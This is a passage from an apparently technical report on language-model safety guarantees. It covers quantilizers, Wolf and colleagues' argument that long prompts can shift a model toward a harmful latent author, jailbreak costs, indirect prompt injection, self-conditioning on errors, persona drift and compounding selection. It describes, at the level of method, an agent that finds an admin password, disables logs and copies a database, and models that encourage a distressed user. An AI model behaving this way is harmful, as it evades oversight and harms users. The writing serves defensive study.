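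### The Llama 2 measurements

Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements that express an unwanted trait, such as low agreeableness or hostility to immigration, to serve as the ill-behaved source, and used the unmodified chat model as the well-behaved source. The estimates β = 20 and β′ = 30 come from this comparison for agreeableness. The distinguishability for the immigration trait was about half as large.

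The researchers also fed the chat model text from a stand-in for the ill-behaved source, one sentence at a time. They used ten prompts, drew 32 responses after each sentence and classified them by hand. Behaviour got worse as the prompts grew longer. A fit to the KL divergence suggested a turning point at about three sentences, close to the one they observed, and the model's default protective prompt delayed the decline by about one sentence. Their estimates of log 1/α across the two traits ran from 18 to 30, which puts the ill-behaved source's weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion.

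These values of α and β depend heavily on the stand-ins. The estimate of α comes from the KL divergence between the original model and a fine-tuned copy, which is nonzero whether or not the original contains anything like the copy. The group also formatted the text differently in the two experiments. In one format, the chat model stayed far from the stand-in despite the harmful text, so it could serve as the well-behaved source. In the other, the harmful text did change its behavior, so the amount of harmful text in the context isn't enough to predict what this model will do. If the stand-in in the first format were a component of the chat model with any appreciable weight, enough of that stand-in's text should have moved the chat model's distribution close to the stand-in's.

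Wolf and colleagues also conjecture from the experiments that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer while making it easier to trigger on purpose. They estimated β at between 1 and 2 for Llama 2 13B without that training, about a fifth of the chat model's value. For example, with ε = 0.1, a model with α = 1/1,000 and β = 2 needs about 5.3 sentences, while one with α of about one in 500 million and β = 10 needs only 2.4, even though it is far safer in ordinary use. However, the experiments don't show the chat model misbehaving sooner. After a single sentence, the model without the training produced bad responses, while the chat model's responses were all still good.

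These results are dated and come from one small model family and two traits that have little to do with catastrophe. The researchers judged each response by its first sentence, and their theorems cover only the next sentence. Extending the theorems to a long plan would require a score for whole passages, with new values of α and β. The stated prompt lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may also work, and developers cannot use the formula to calculate a safe length.

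### What the argument assumes

Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as covering any behaviour that has some finite probability of appearing, but Theorem 1 requires more than that. A model that ignores its context and writes a harmful sentence at random, once in a million sentences, has a positive probability of harm that no prompt can change. This model also can't be written as a mixture that satisfies the theorem, because a source that stays harmful for hundreds of sentences would have to account for some fixed share α of the model's texts, and the model almost never writes a text like that.

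The evidence on personas in the previous section suggests that something like the mixture is often a fair description of real language models. But the theorem also requires a bad author who stays bad after every prompt and whose writing always remains distinguishable from a good author's. Wolf and colleagues relax the second condition by letting the evidence in each sentence shrink in proportion to 1/n^η after n sentences, with η below 1. The total evidence then grows roughly as β · n^(1 − η), the same shape that Bigelow and colleagues measured for personas.

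A prompt that tips the odds still exists, but it may be much longer. With η = 0.5, the example that needed 2.4 sentences needs about 5.6. If β were 1 instead of 10, the length would rise from about 24 sentences to about 560. If η were above 1, the total evidence would be bounded, and a small enough α would be safe against prompts of any length that work this way. No one has shown that any real model has this property.

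If α is exactly zero, no prompt can make an ill-behaved source more likely, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. Ordinary safety training doesn't reduce α to zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes such training as "support-preserving", meaning that it makes some outputs less likely but none impossible. The paper points out that no amount of this reweighting can achieve what deleting the harmful outputs would. Still, giving every harmful text a tiny nonzero probability is a much weaker property than Theorem 1 requires, as the model that ignores its context shows.

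Dutt and colleagues also placed filters around a range of current models and gave the filters a growing budget of queries. One filter draws several answers and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk, which is best-of-n with a safety score. The measured harm rate fell as the budget grew, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. But the researchers identified harm by matching keywords, so some of the answers still counted as harmful could be harmless ones that contain a listed word.

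Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without splitting the model into good and bad authors. They divide a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it), and the adversary can change only the query. For a harmful concept, the model is in the "harmful zone" if its harmful answers have a total probability of at least some threshold p. When p = q, that zone is exactly where a quantilizer's upper bound on the probability of harm reaches 100%.

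They argue that an adversary can move a model into this zone, given certain assumptions. One is that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, so this argument, too, depends on training suppressing harm without removing it. They also propose a change to the training objective and report that it made models safer on two standard collections of harmful requests, so changing the training can make the failure rarer even though it can't rule it out.

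Developers could aim closer to zero by keeping harmful material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cites early evidence that removing certain sources can stop a model from learning harmful capabilities while it keeps benign ones, but adds that it remains unclear how precisely this works in practice. Filtering the data is the most direct answer to the impossibility arguments because it challenges the premise they share. It suits specialized technical knowledge better than general traits such as dishonesty, which appear throughout human writing.

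### How hard the prompt is to find

Theorem 1 proves that a bad prompt exists, but its construction samples the prompt from P₋, which outsiders don't have. The experiments had to use a fine-tuned copy of the model instead. An adversary with such a source can find a prompt easily. Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long samples from it will work, and with their estimates for agreeableness, six sentences would be enough at least nine times in ten. An adversary without one has to search for a prompt, which may be easy or impractical.

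A developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst context is that somebody will actually find with a given amount of time, money and skill. This ranges from close to the average over ordinary prompts, if they make no effort, to the maximum over all contexts, if their effort is unlimited. Recent measurements give some idea of where current models fall in this range.

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well companies' safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developer wants it to refuse. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many such requests, for every system it had tested. Under these attacks, the worst contexts known, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

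However, the effort required rose sharply between two models released six months apart. Experts seeking help with biological misuse needed ten minutes to get it from the earlier model and more than seven hours from the later one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that protection is uneven, with attacks taking about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that models with publicly available weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the improvement to companies' work on defences.

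In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. With such a jailbreak in the context, a quantilizer's bound excludes nothing unless q is above 0.75, and a q that high leaves almost no selection.

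| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimate above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimate above $14,000 |

FAR.AI points out that these prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also tested only a representative set of attacks, so a model may have universal jailbreaks even if the tests found none. Still, $14,000 is more than two hundred times $58, and we could not tell these models apart using Theorem 1 alone.

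Many of these tests cover the whole product, including separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Those programs don't protect a quantilizer while it samples directly from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more relevant to the base distribution because its jailbreak tests leave out the safeguards OpenAI adds in production. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra, its newest flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of a gain like this can come from the choice of prompts. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of adversarial prompts with attackers aimed at earlier models, which makes those models look worse.

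Another OpenAI test comes closer to the worst case. An automated attacker gets n attempts and adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. A model with a high pass rate on single attempts can still have a low pass rate over many. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

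### Hostile text from third parties

The adversary can be someone other than the user. When a model reads a web page, an email or the output of another program, that text becomes part of its context. An attacker can plant instructions in the text to try to redirect the model, which is known as indirect prompt injection. The attack can work even when the user and the developer are both careful and well-meaning.

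The mixture suggests that a good defence would have to keep track of who wrote each part of the context. A careful assistant can read a criminal's email without becoming a criminal, and it is about as likely as a reckless one to come across such an email while doing its job. If the model treats the email as something the assistant found, the email is therefore little evidence about the assistant, and the odds barely change. But the odds can shift as quickly as they do in Theorem 1 if the model treats the email as the assistant's own writing or as instructions from its user.

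Astra raised the rate of resistance to indirect prompt injection from 96.23% to 99.79% on OpenAI's tests, which cuts the failure rate from about one in 27 to one in 476. OpenAI separately tests resistance to users who try to override the developer's instructions, and that rate is 99.99%. OpenAI ran these tests with its own automated attacker, of the same general kind that it uses for training, so a different attacker might do better.

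A quantilizer's effect on a 0.21% failure rate depends on how the failures are spread across hostile texts. If every text succeeds about once in 476 tries, the base's harm rate is 0.21% in each of those contexts, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to 2.1%. If one text in 476 succeeds every time and the rest never do, selection can't raise the average harm rate, because harm is already certain in the bad contexts and absent from the others. But an attacker who finds one of those texts can reuse it. An average over attacks doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer would need the failure rate for each text.

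Even without such a text, an attacker can succeed through repeated attempts. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, 100 independent attempts against the model alone have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. If the 0.1-quantilizer fails at its maximum rate of 2.1% per attempt, that chance rises to about 88%. An agent that reads web pages all day may encounter that many attempts without its user seeing any of them.

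## How a model's own unselected output changes what it writes next

A hostile prompt comes from someone else, but in a long task the model itself writes most of the context. If the model predicted human text perfectly and wrote by plain sampling, with nothing picking out the better outputs, it would not drift from human text as its own output built up in the context. Its texts would be distributed like human texts at any length.

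### Why feedback alone causes no shift

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a text of three tokens a, b and c after a context x, the chain rule of probability gives

P(a, b, c | x) = P(a | x) · P(b | x, a) · P(c | x, a, b)

and longer texts just add more factors. Each factor on the right is a next-token prediction whose context includes the tokens already written. Sampling tokens one by one and feeding each back into the context therefore amounts to drawing the whole text at once from the distribution on the left. If every prediction is exactly right for human text, every whole text is as probable as it is in human writing.

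Suppose 2% of the letters people write contain a threat in the first paragraph, and half of those contain another in the second. A perfect predictor also writes a threat in the first paragraph 2% of the time. That threat makes a second one far more likely, just as it does in human letters, so 1% of the predictor's letters contain both, the same share as for people.

The mixture of latent authors behaves in the same way. Each sentence the model writes is evidence about the author and changes the weights, but the changes cancel on average:

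Σ P(y | x) · w(a | x, y) = w(a | x)

The sum runs over every possible output y. By Bayes' rule, w(a | x, y) equals w(a | x) · P_a(y | x) / P(y | x), so P(y | x) cancels and the remaining probabilities P_a(y | x) add up to 1.

In the earlier example with careful and reckless writers, the reckless ones start with a weight of 0.1%. Once the model has written enough, about one transcript in 1,000 almost certainly has a reckless author, and the rest almost certainly have a careful one. The harm rate averaged over all these transcripts is still 0.02%, so the average limit at q = 0.1 is still 0.2%. But in the reckless transcript the base's harm rate is 20%, which makes the limit there 200%, and a limit above 100% is vacuous.

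The average can shift only if the model's predictions are wrong, if some step selects among its outputs, or if text from elsewhere enters the context. Many systems already depart from plain sampling by lowering the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most likely token. If 70% of people would continue a sentence one way and 30% another, a model at temperature zero never writes the second continuation.

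### Human-written contexts and the model's own

During training, a model predicts each token of human text from the tokens before it, so training reduces its average error in contexts that people wrote. When the model writes, the earlier tokens are its own. If it makes a mistake that no person would make, it has to predict the next token from a context that the training data barely covers.

Researchers in robotics studied this problem long before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on what the copying errors can cost. If the system errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each of T steps costs at most 1, then

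cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + T² · ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for how errors compound. If a system has probability ε of making its first error at each step, the probability that this error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). A system that never recovers then has T − t + 1 bad steps out of T, including step t. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the average is about 4.9 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps. Over 200 steps, the average without recovery rises to about 19, nearly four times as many, while the average for independent errors only doubles.

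Some problems are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem where the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula. For the same ε and 100 steps, the formula gives about 4.7. The paper's remedy is to let the partly trained system act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and train on those answers too. The extra cost is then at most u · T · ε, where ε is now the error rate in the system's own situations and u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

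More recent work shows that ordinary training can avoid the quadratic growth. The bound depends only on how often the imitator and the expert disagree, whereas language models train on log loss, which rises sharply when the model gives a low probability to what the human wrote. Summed over a text, log loss measures how probable the model makes the text as a whole. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that this training can give guarantees that don't depend on length, provided that some setting of the model matches the expert exactly and the total penalty for mistakes has a fixed ceiling. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitators worse. Results on generated text were similar but less clear-cut.

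For language models, the guarantee can be written as

model's harm rate ≤ human harm rate + D

where D is a measure of distance (the Hellinger distance) between the model's distribution over whole texts and the human one. It shrinks as the training data grows. However, D is added to the harm rate, so it has to be tiny before it says much about rare harms. If people write something harmful once in 100,000 texts and D is 0.01, the model's harm rate could be about 1%, and a 0.1-quantilizer's about 10%.

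The requirement that the model can match the expert exactly is also strong, since a network of limited size probably can't represent everything people write. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when it can't. They construct cases where the square of D grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though a much better setting of the same model exists. They also prove that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token faces this growth in the worst case. Another method avoids it in theory but takes too much computation to be practical. In theory, then, a real model could drift as it writes, and only experiments can establish how fast.

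### Errors that make further errors likelier

The most direct experiments use a task so simple that nearly every mistake is a failure of execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the user supplies one or more words, and the model must look up their values and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The user supplies the plan and all the facts, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

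All but the smallest of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the conversation. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so this decline isn't just earlier mistakes carried forward in the total.

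The decline could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the fraction that were wrong from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, many models did worse than on their first turn, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

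Increasing model size prevented the loss of accuracy caused by long histories, but not the loss caused by errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its context. A model that is better at prediction is also better at continuing the patterns in its history, including mistakes.

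The latent-author account fits this explanation, but a perfect predictor's average error rate wouldn't rise. The account must therefore also include the errors a real model makes because it is weak at arithmetic, whatever kind of clerk it is imitating. Once such an error is in the context, it looks just like a careless clerk's mistake.

Suppose careless clerks get half their sums wrong, careful ones get one in 1,000 wrong, and one clerk in 1,000 is careless. A single wrong sum multiplies the odds that the clerk is careless by 500, from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 2. A model predicting the clerk's next line would then raise the chance of an error from 0.15% to about 17%. If the model made the first error itself, the whole increase comes from treating its own output as evidence about a clerk who doesn't exist. Each correct sum afterwards roughly halves the odds of carelessness, so the model may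 recover, but another error would raise them again.

Experiments with artificial histories show that errors in the context cause more errors, but not how often this happens in real work. Sinha and colleagues looked for this self-conditioning by hand in another group's annotated records of failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents. They judged that something similar to it occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one WebShop run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers say it is hard to judge objectively whether a step in such tasks is correct.

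These mistakes aren't necessarily harmful. Self-conditioning would directly threaten a quantilizer's guarantee if one harmful action made further harmful actions more likely. The mechanism suggests that this could happen, but a task that only involves keeping a running total can't show whether it does.

### What reduces self-conditioning

"Thinking" models, which write out private reasoning before each answer, resisted the effect. Sinha and colleagues tested thinking versions of Qwen3 and found that accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of just continuing the text. Another possible reason they give is that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier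 answers.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still made more errors after faulty histories, even when the researchers wrote matching reasoning into those histories. The thinking models' protection therefore probably does not come from the extra text. Their reasoning is self-generated context, which shows that a model's own output can also make it more reliable.

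The influence of earlier answers may be easier to resist in this task than in others. The user's messages contain everything needed to work out the total, so a model can ignore its own answers and start again. It can't do that with a half-finished negotiation or a program it has been editing for hours, because its earlier output is part of what it has to work with.

A simpler remedy is to delete old turns. Gemma 3 12B did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context, and it kept going longer with shorter windows. This works because a running total depends only on the previous total and the new word. In a task where the model still needed a warning from turn 3, deleting old turns would remove that warning.

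Telling models to check their previous answer before continuing helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and the models then collapsed sooner. The thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote helped only slightly. Voting can remove random errors, but all the answers are sampled from the same conditional distribution, so they share any tendency the faulty history has produced.

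### Wrong values that persist

A wrong answer in the history can also do damage without lowering the model's later accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests this with a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model writes how many it has processed so far, copies a code, adds two numbers, repeats a random token and flags the code if it has already seen it. The model's answers stay in its context throughout.

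Qwen3-8B, running without thinking, made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of two computers. Serval then replaced one of its counts, at about step 100, with the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, each later step was correct, since the model had added 1 to its previous count. The model's task was to carry the count forward, so it may have been applying a rule of adding 1 to its last value. It may also have been merely continuing a pattern, and the experiment doesn't show which. The same thing might happen with a more serious error, such as a false note that a user has already approved a payment.

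Text from outside the model could also cause the counter to fail. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both computers, while the model's accuracy on the current record changed much less. Adding a list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, also made the counter fail in all 20 runs, although it reduced errors in recognizing repeated codes.

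Stating the correct count before every message was the most effective repair. In a test of 200 steps with irrelevant text throughout, the count was wrong on 37% of lines without the reminder and on none with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. Giving the reminder once, just after the first error, was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received it, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered but later failed again, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge.

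The reminders came from a program that always had the right count. An agent in ordinary use would need another trustworthy record, such as a database that the model cannot edit. Serval's results also come from one small model doing an artificial task at a temperature of zero. Faulty history did not cause all the errors. Even in runs with no earlier errors, the model got worse at recognizing repeated codes after step 200, although this comparison rests on only a handful of mistakes.

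### Drift away from the assistant's character

The character a model portrays can also change over a conversation, and this is closer to the kind of shift that could raise a quantilizer's base rate of harm. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this character inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its usual assistant character at that moment.

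The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to their assistant character in coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models and all three AIs that played the user, though real users might behave differently.

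The model's own output was probably not the main cause of the drift. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. That message's content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since the previous reply. Requests for practical help kept the model near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The model's earlier replies can still affect its position indirectly by influencing what the user says next.

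The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen began answering unethical questions after a prompt told it to act as a broker of inside information. After a series of ordinary questions about investing, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. Its own answers in the assistant's usual style may have helped restore that character, much as a model's refusals can make a hostile user's later requests less likely to succeed, but the change of subject alone could have been enough.

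The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant end of the axis was associated with harmful replies. They gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then one of 440 harmful requests. The model complied with the harmful request more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

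However, distance from the assistant alone is a poor measure of harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The role instructions also remained in the context for the second request, so we can't tell from this test whether the model complied because of its first reply or because of the instructions that produced it.

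Some of the conversations were plainly dangerous. In one, a simulated user became increasingly attached to Llama and then talked of leaving the world behind, which the model encouraged. In another, Qwen told a user that they were not losing touch with reality, even though the user's family was worried about them. No one in these conversations asked the model for anything harmful, so a filter for hostile prompts would have had little to detect.

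Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from its assistant character. At each chosen layer of the network, it applies

h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

where h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to τ and leaves everything else about the activations alone. They set τ at about the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

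When prompts told the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Llama recognized the user's distress and Qwen stopped endorsing the delusions. The replays reused the original user messages, so they don't show how the conversations would have gone if the users had responded to the better answers.

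For a quantilizer, capping changes the base distribution, so the cost bound applies relative to the capped model. But a 60% cut may be too small to make the bound useful against hostile prompts. Without capping, those persona prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, and a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35%. At q = 0.1, the bound would still be above 100%, so it would rule nothing out. Capping may be more useful for gradual drift in ordinary conversations, where the base's harm rate starts much lower. The method also needs testing on newer models, since none of the three was at the frontier and the researchers ran them all without reasoning.

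### Conversations between two copies

When two copies of a model talk to each other, they generate everything after the opening instruction. Anthropic described such conversations in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports how the model behaved in testing. The copies tended to move from philosophical talk about consciousness to profuse gratitude, and then to spiritual themes, emoji and descriptions of silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern that a system keeps settling into. According to a forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies end up there.

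The pattern also appeared outside these conversations. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes the system card as saying that it appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated evaluations that gave models a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The card also says, as quoted there, that the pattern emerged without any training intended to produce it.

If the model predicted human conversation perfectly, feedback could not cause this convergence, because two copies would talk about as wide a range of things as two people do. But developers train assistants to reply to users, and another assistant is an unusual user. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about the system card, the interviewer describes the convergence as a kind of feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to having an AI copy an image repeatedly, which usually ends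 in a caricature.

When two copies of a model talk to each other, a small bias is enough to create a feedback loop. Suppose each reply is 10% more effusive than the message it answers. A human user would probably respond in a calmer tone, so the bias would hardly show. Another copy adds its own 10%, and after 30 replies the tone is about 17 times as effusive as at the start. No single reply has to differ much from how the model would respond in an ordinary conversation.

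Newer models tend to discuss different subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests in which each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, opening with variations on an instruction to act freely.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
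| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |

The 35% for Opus 4 is probably lower than the forum post's 100% because the two figures measure different things. A conversation can turn to spiritual language by the end without having consciousness as its main topic. The differences between models suggest that where a conversation ends up depends on training. Feedback amplifies whatever bias a model has, so results for one model may not apply to its successor.

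Ending the conversation earlier can limit the effect. When Anthropic let the models stop at any point, they did so after about seven turns, according to Nautilus. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. A fixed limit on turns might also work, but it would be a poor solution for an agent whose task takes hundreds of steps.

Talk of consciousness and gratitude is strange but mostly harmless, and a model that abandons a harmful task for it may even become safer. A topic could go from 1% to 72% of a model's conversations without changing a quantilizer's limit on expected harm, as long as the harm rate stayed the same. The same kind of loop could amplify a bias toward deception or recklessness, if a model had one. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to count harmful outputs as conversations grow longer.

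## What selection adds when selected outputs are fed back

Under plain sampling, a model's output drifts from human text only because of prediction errors. Selection can make it drift further, even if the model predicts perfectly. When an agent quantilizes every step of a task, each chosen output joins the context, and the next candidates come from the model's distribution given that new context. The theorem still limits the harm that selection adds at each step, but only relative to plain sampling from the same context, which earlier selections have already influenced.

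### How the factor compounds

Let x be the starting context and y₁ to y_t the outputs chosen over t steps. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, and each of those is at most 1/q times the base's:

Q(y₁, …, y_t | x) = Q(y₁ | x) · Q(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · Q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

Q(y₁, …, y_t | x) ≤ (1/q)^t · P(y₁, …, y_t | x)

As in the single-step proof, multiplying the bound on each sequence's probability by the sequence's cost and summing shows that the expected cost is at most (1/q)^t times the base distribution's. For best-of-n, the factor is n^t. Test results or user replies that arrive between steps don't increase the factor, because they are equally likely with or without selection, given the same history.

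At q = 0.1, the factor is 1,000 after three steps and 10 billion after ten. The ten-step bound is therefore vacuous for any harm that the base distribution would produce more than once in 10 billion runs.

Some harms do reach the limit. Suppose an agent on a company's servers can do serious damage only by finding an administrator's password, using it to switch off the logs, and then copying the customer database. The base takes each step 1% of the time, given the ones before, so it completes all three once in a million runs. If each step also makes the agent faster at its assigned task, each may rank at the top of its round. A 0.1-quantilizer would then take each step 10% of the time and complete all three once in 1,000 runs. Best-of-10 would take each step about 9.6% of the time and complete all three about once in 1,100 runs.

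The full factor applies only when the harm depends on several separate choices and the score favours the harmful option at each one. If every option in a round scores the same and the quantilizer breaks ties at random, selection adds nothing in that round. If the score ranks switching off the logs last, the quantilizer never switches them off, so the damage never happens.

The factor is also much smaller when one bad step is enough to cause harm. If the base's harm rate is at most p in every context that the process reaches, the quantilizer's is at most p/q per step. By the union bound, the chance of any harm in t steps is then at most t · p/q. But p must hold in contexts that selection has already influenced, and a developer who measured it only on ordinary runs doesn't know whether it does.

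Taylor knew of the problem. According to MIRI, her paper shows that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". Repetition alone is harmless if a choice in one round affects neither the context nor the cost of another, because the total cost is then a sum of single-round costs and stays within 1/q times the base's total. An agent's steps rarely meet this condition, since the agent keeps earlier work in the context to build on it.

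The KL divergence of the whole sequence also adds up over the steps, to at most t · log(1/q). Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a tighter limit for best-of-n that Beirami and colleagues proved:

KL(B ‖ P) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10, this gives 1.4 per step instead of 2.3, or 70 instead of 115 over 50 steps. Either total is far too large to rule out a rare catastrophe, and the process may reach much of that total in the first few steps.

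### Selecting once among whole runs

A designer can avoid the compounding by selecting only once. The model completes the whole task several times by plain sampling, and the quantilizer then ranks the finished runs and returns one from the top tenth. Each whole run is now the output y in the original theorem, so the factor is 1/q regardless of the number of steps. In the customer database example, the limit falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

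| Steps the harm requires, at 1% each | Base | Selecting at every step, q = 0.1 | Selecting once among runs, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Carey handled multi-step tasks in this way, treating whole policies as the options and the return over an entire episode as the score.

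Selecting among whole runs also lets a developer estimate the base's harm rate from ordinary unselected runs. The model never has a selected passage in its context while it is writing, so these are the same runs that the quantilizer will choose from.

Selecting once among whole runs is weaker than selecting at every step, because the factor that limits harm also limits success. Suppose an excellent result requires three good steps, each of which the base takes 10% of the time. Selecting at every step with q = 0.1 can produce that result every time. The base produces it in one run out of 1,000, so selecting once among whole runs with the same q produces it at most 1% of the time.

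Both methods require about the same compute at these settings, since ten candidates at each of three steps and ten complete three-step runs both involve generating 30 steps. To guarantee the excellent result by selecting among whole runs, the designer would need q = 0.001, which takes roughly 1,000 runs, or 3,000 steps. The factor would then also be 1,000. Selecting among whole runs is safer at a given q mainly because it selects less. Over 50 steps, it would take about 10^50 whole runs to match stepwise selection, so stepwise selection gives a designer far more optimization than they could otherwise achieve, and probably more than they intended.

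Selecting among finished runs also requires being able to discard the others. That is easy when an agent writes a program in an isolated copy of a codebase, but an agent negotiating with a customer can't send ten opening offers and keep the conversation that went best. It could rehearse against a simulated customer, but the runs it ranks would be only as realistic as the simulation.

A designer can reduce the total factor by selecting at fewer steps or by selecting more weakly at each step. If only k of the steps involve selection, the factor is (1/q)^k. In a 50-step task with q = 0.1, an agent that quantilizes only its initial plan and its final report, and samples everything else plainly, has a factor of 100 instead of 10^50. To keep the total at 10 while selecting at all 50 steps, the designer must limit each step to a factor of about 1.047, which corresponds to q = 0.955. The quantilizer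 then discards the worst 4.5% of candidates at every step, which might remove obvious blunders but won't find anything exceptional.

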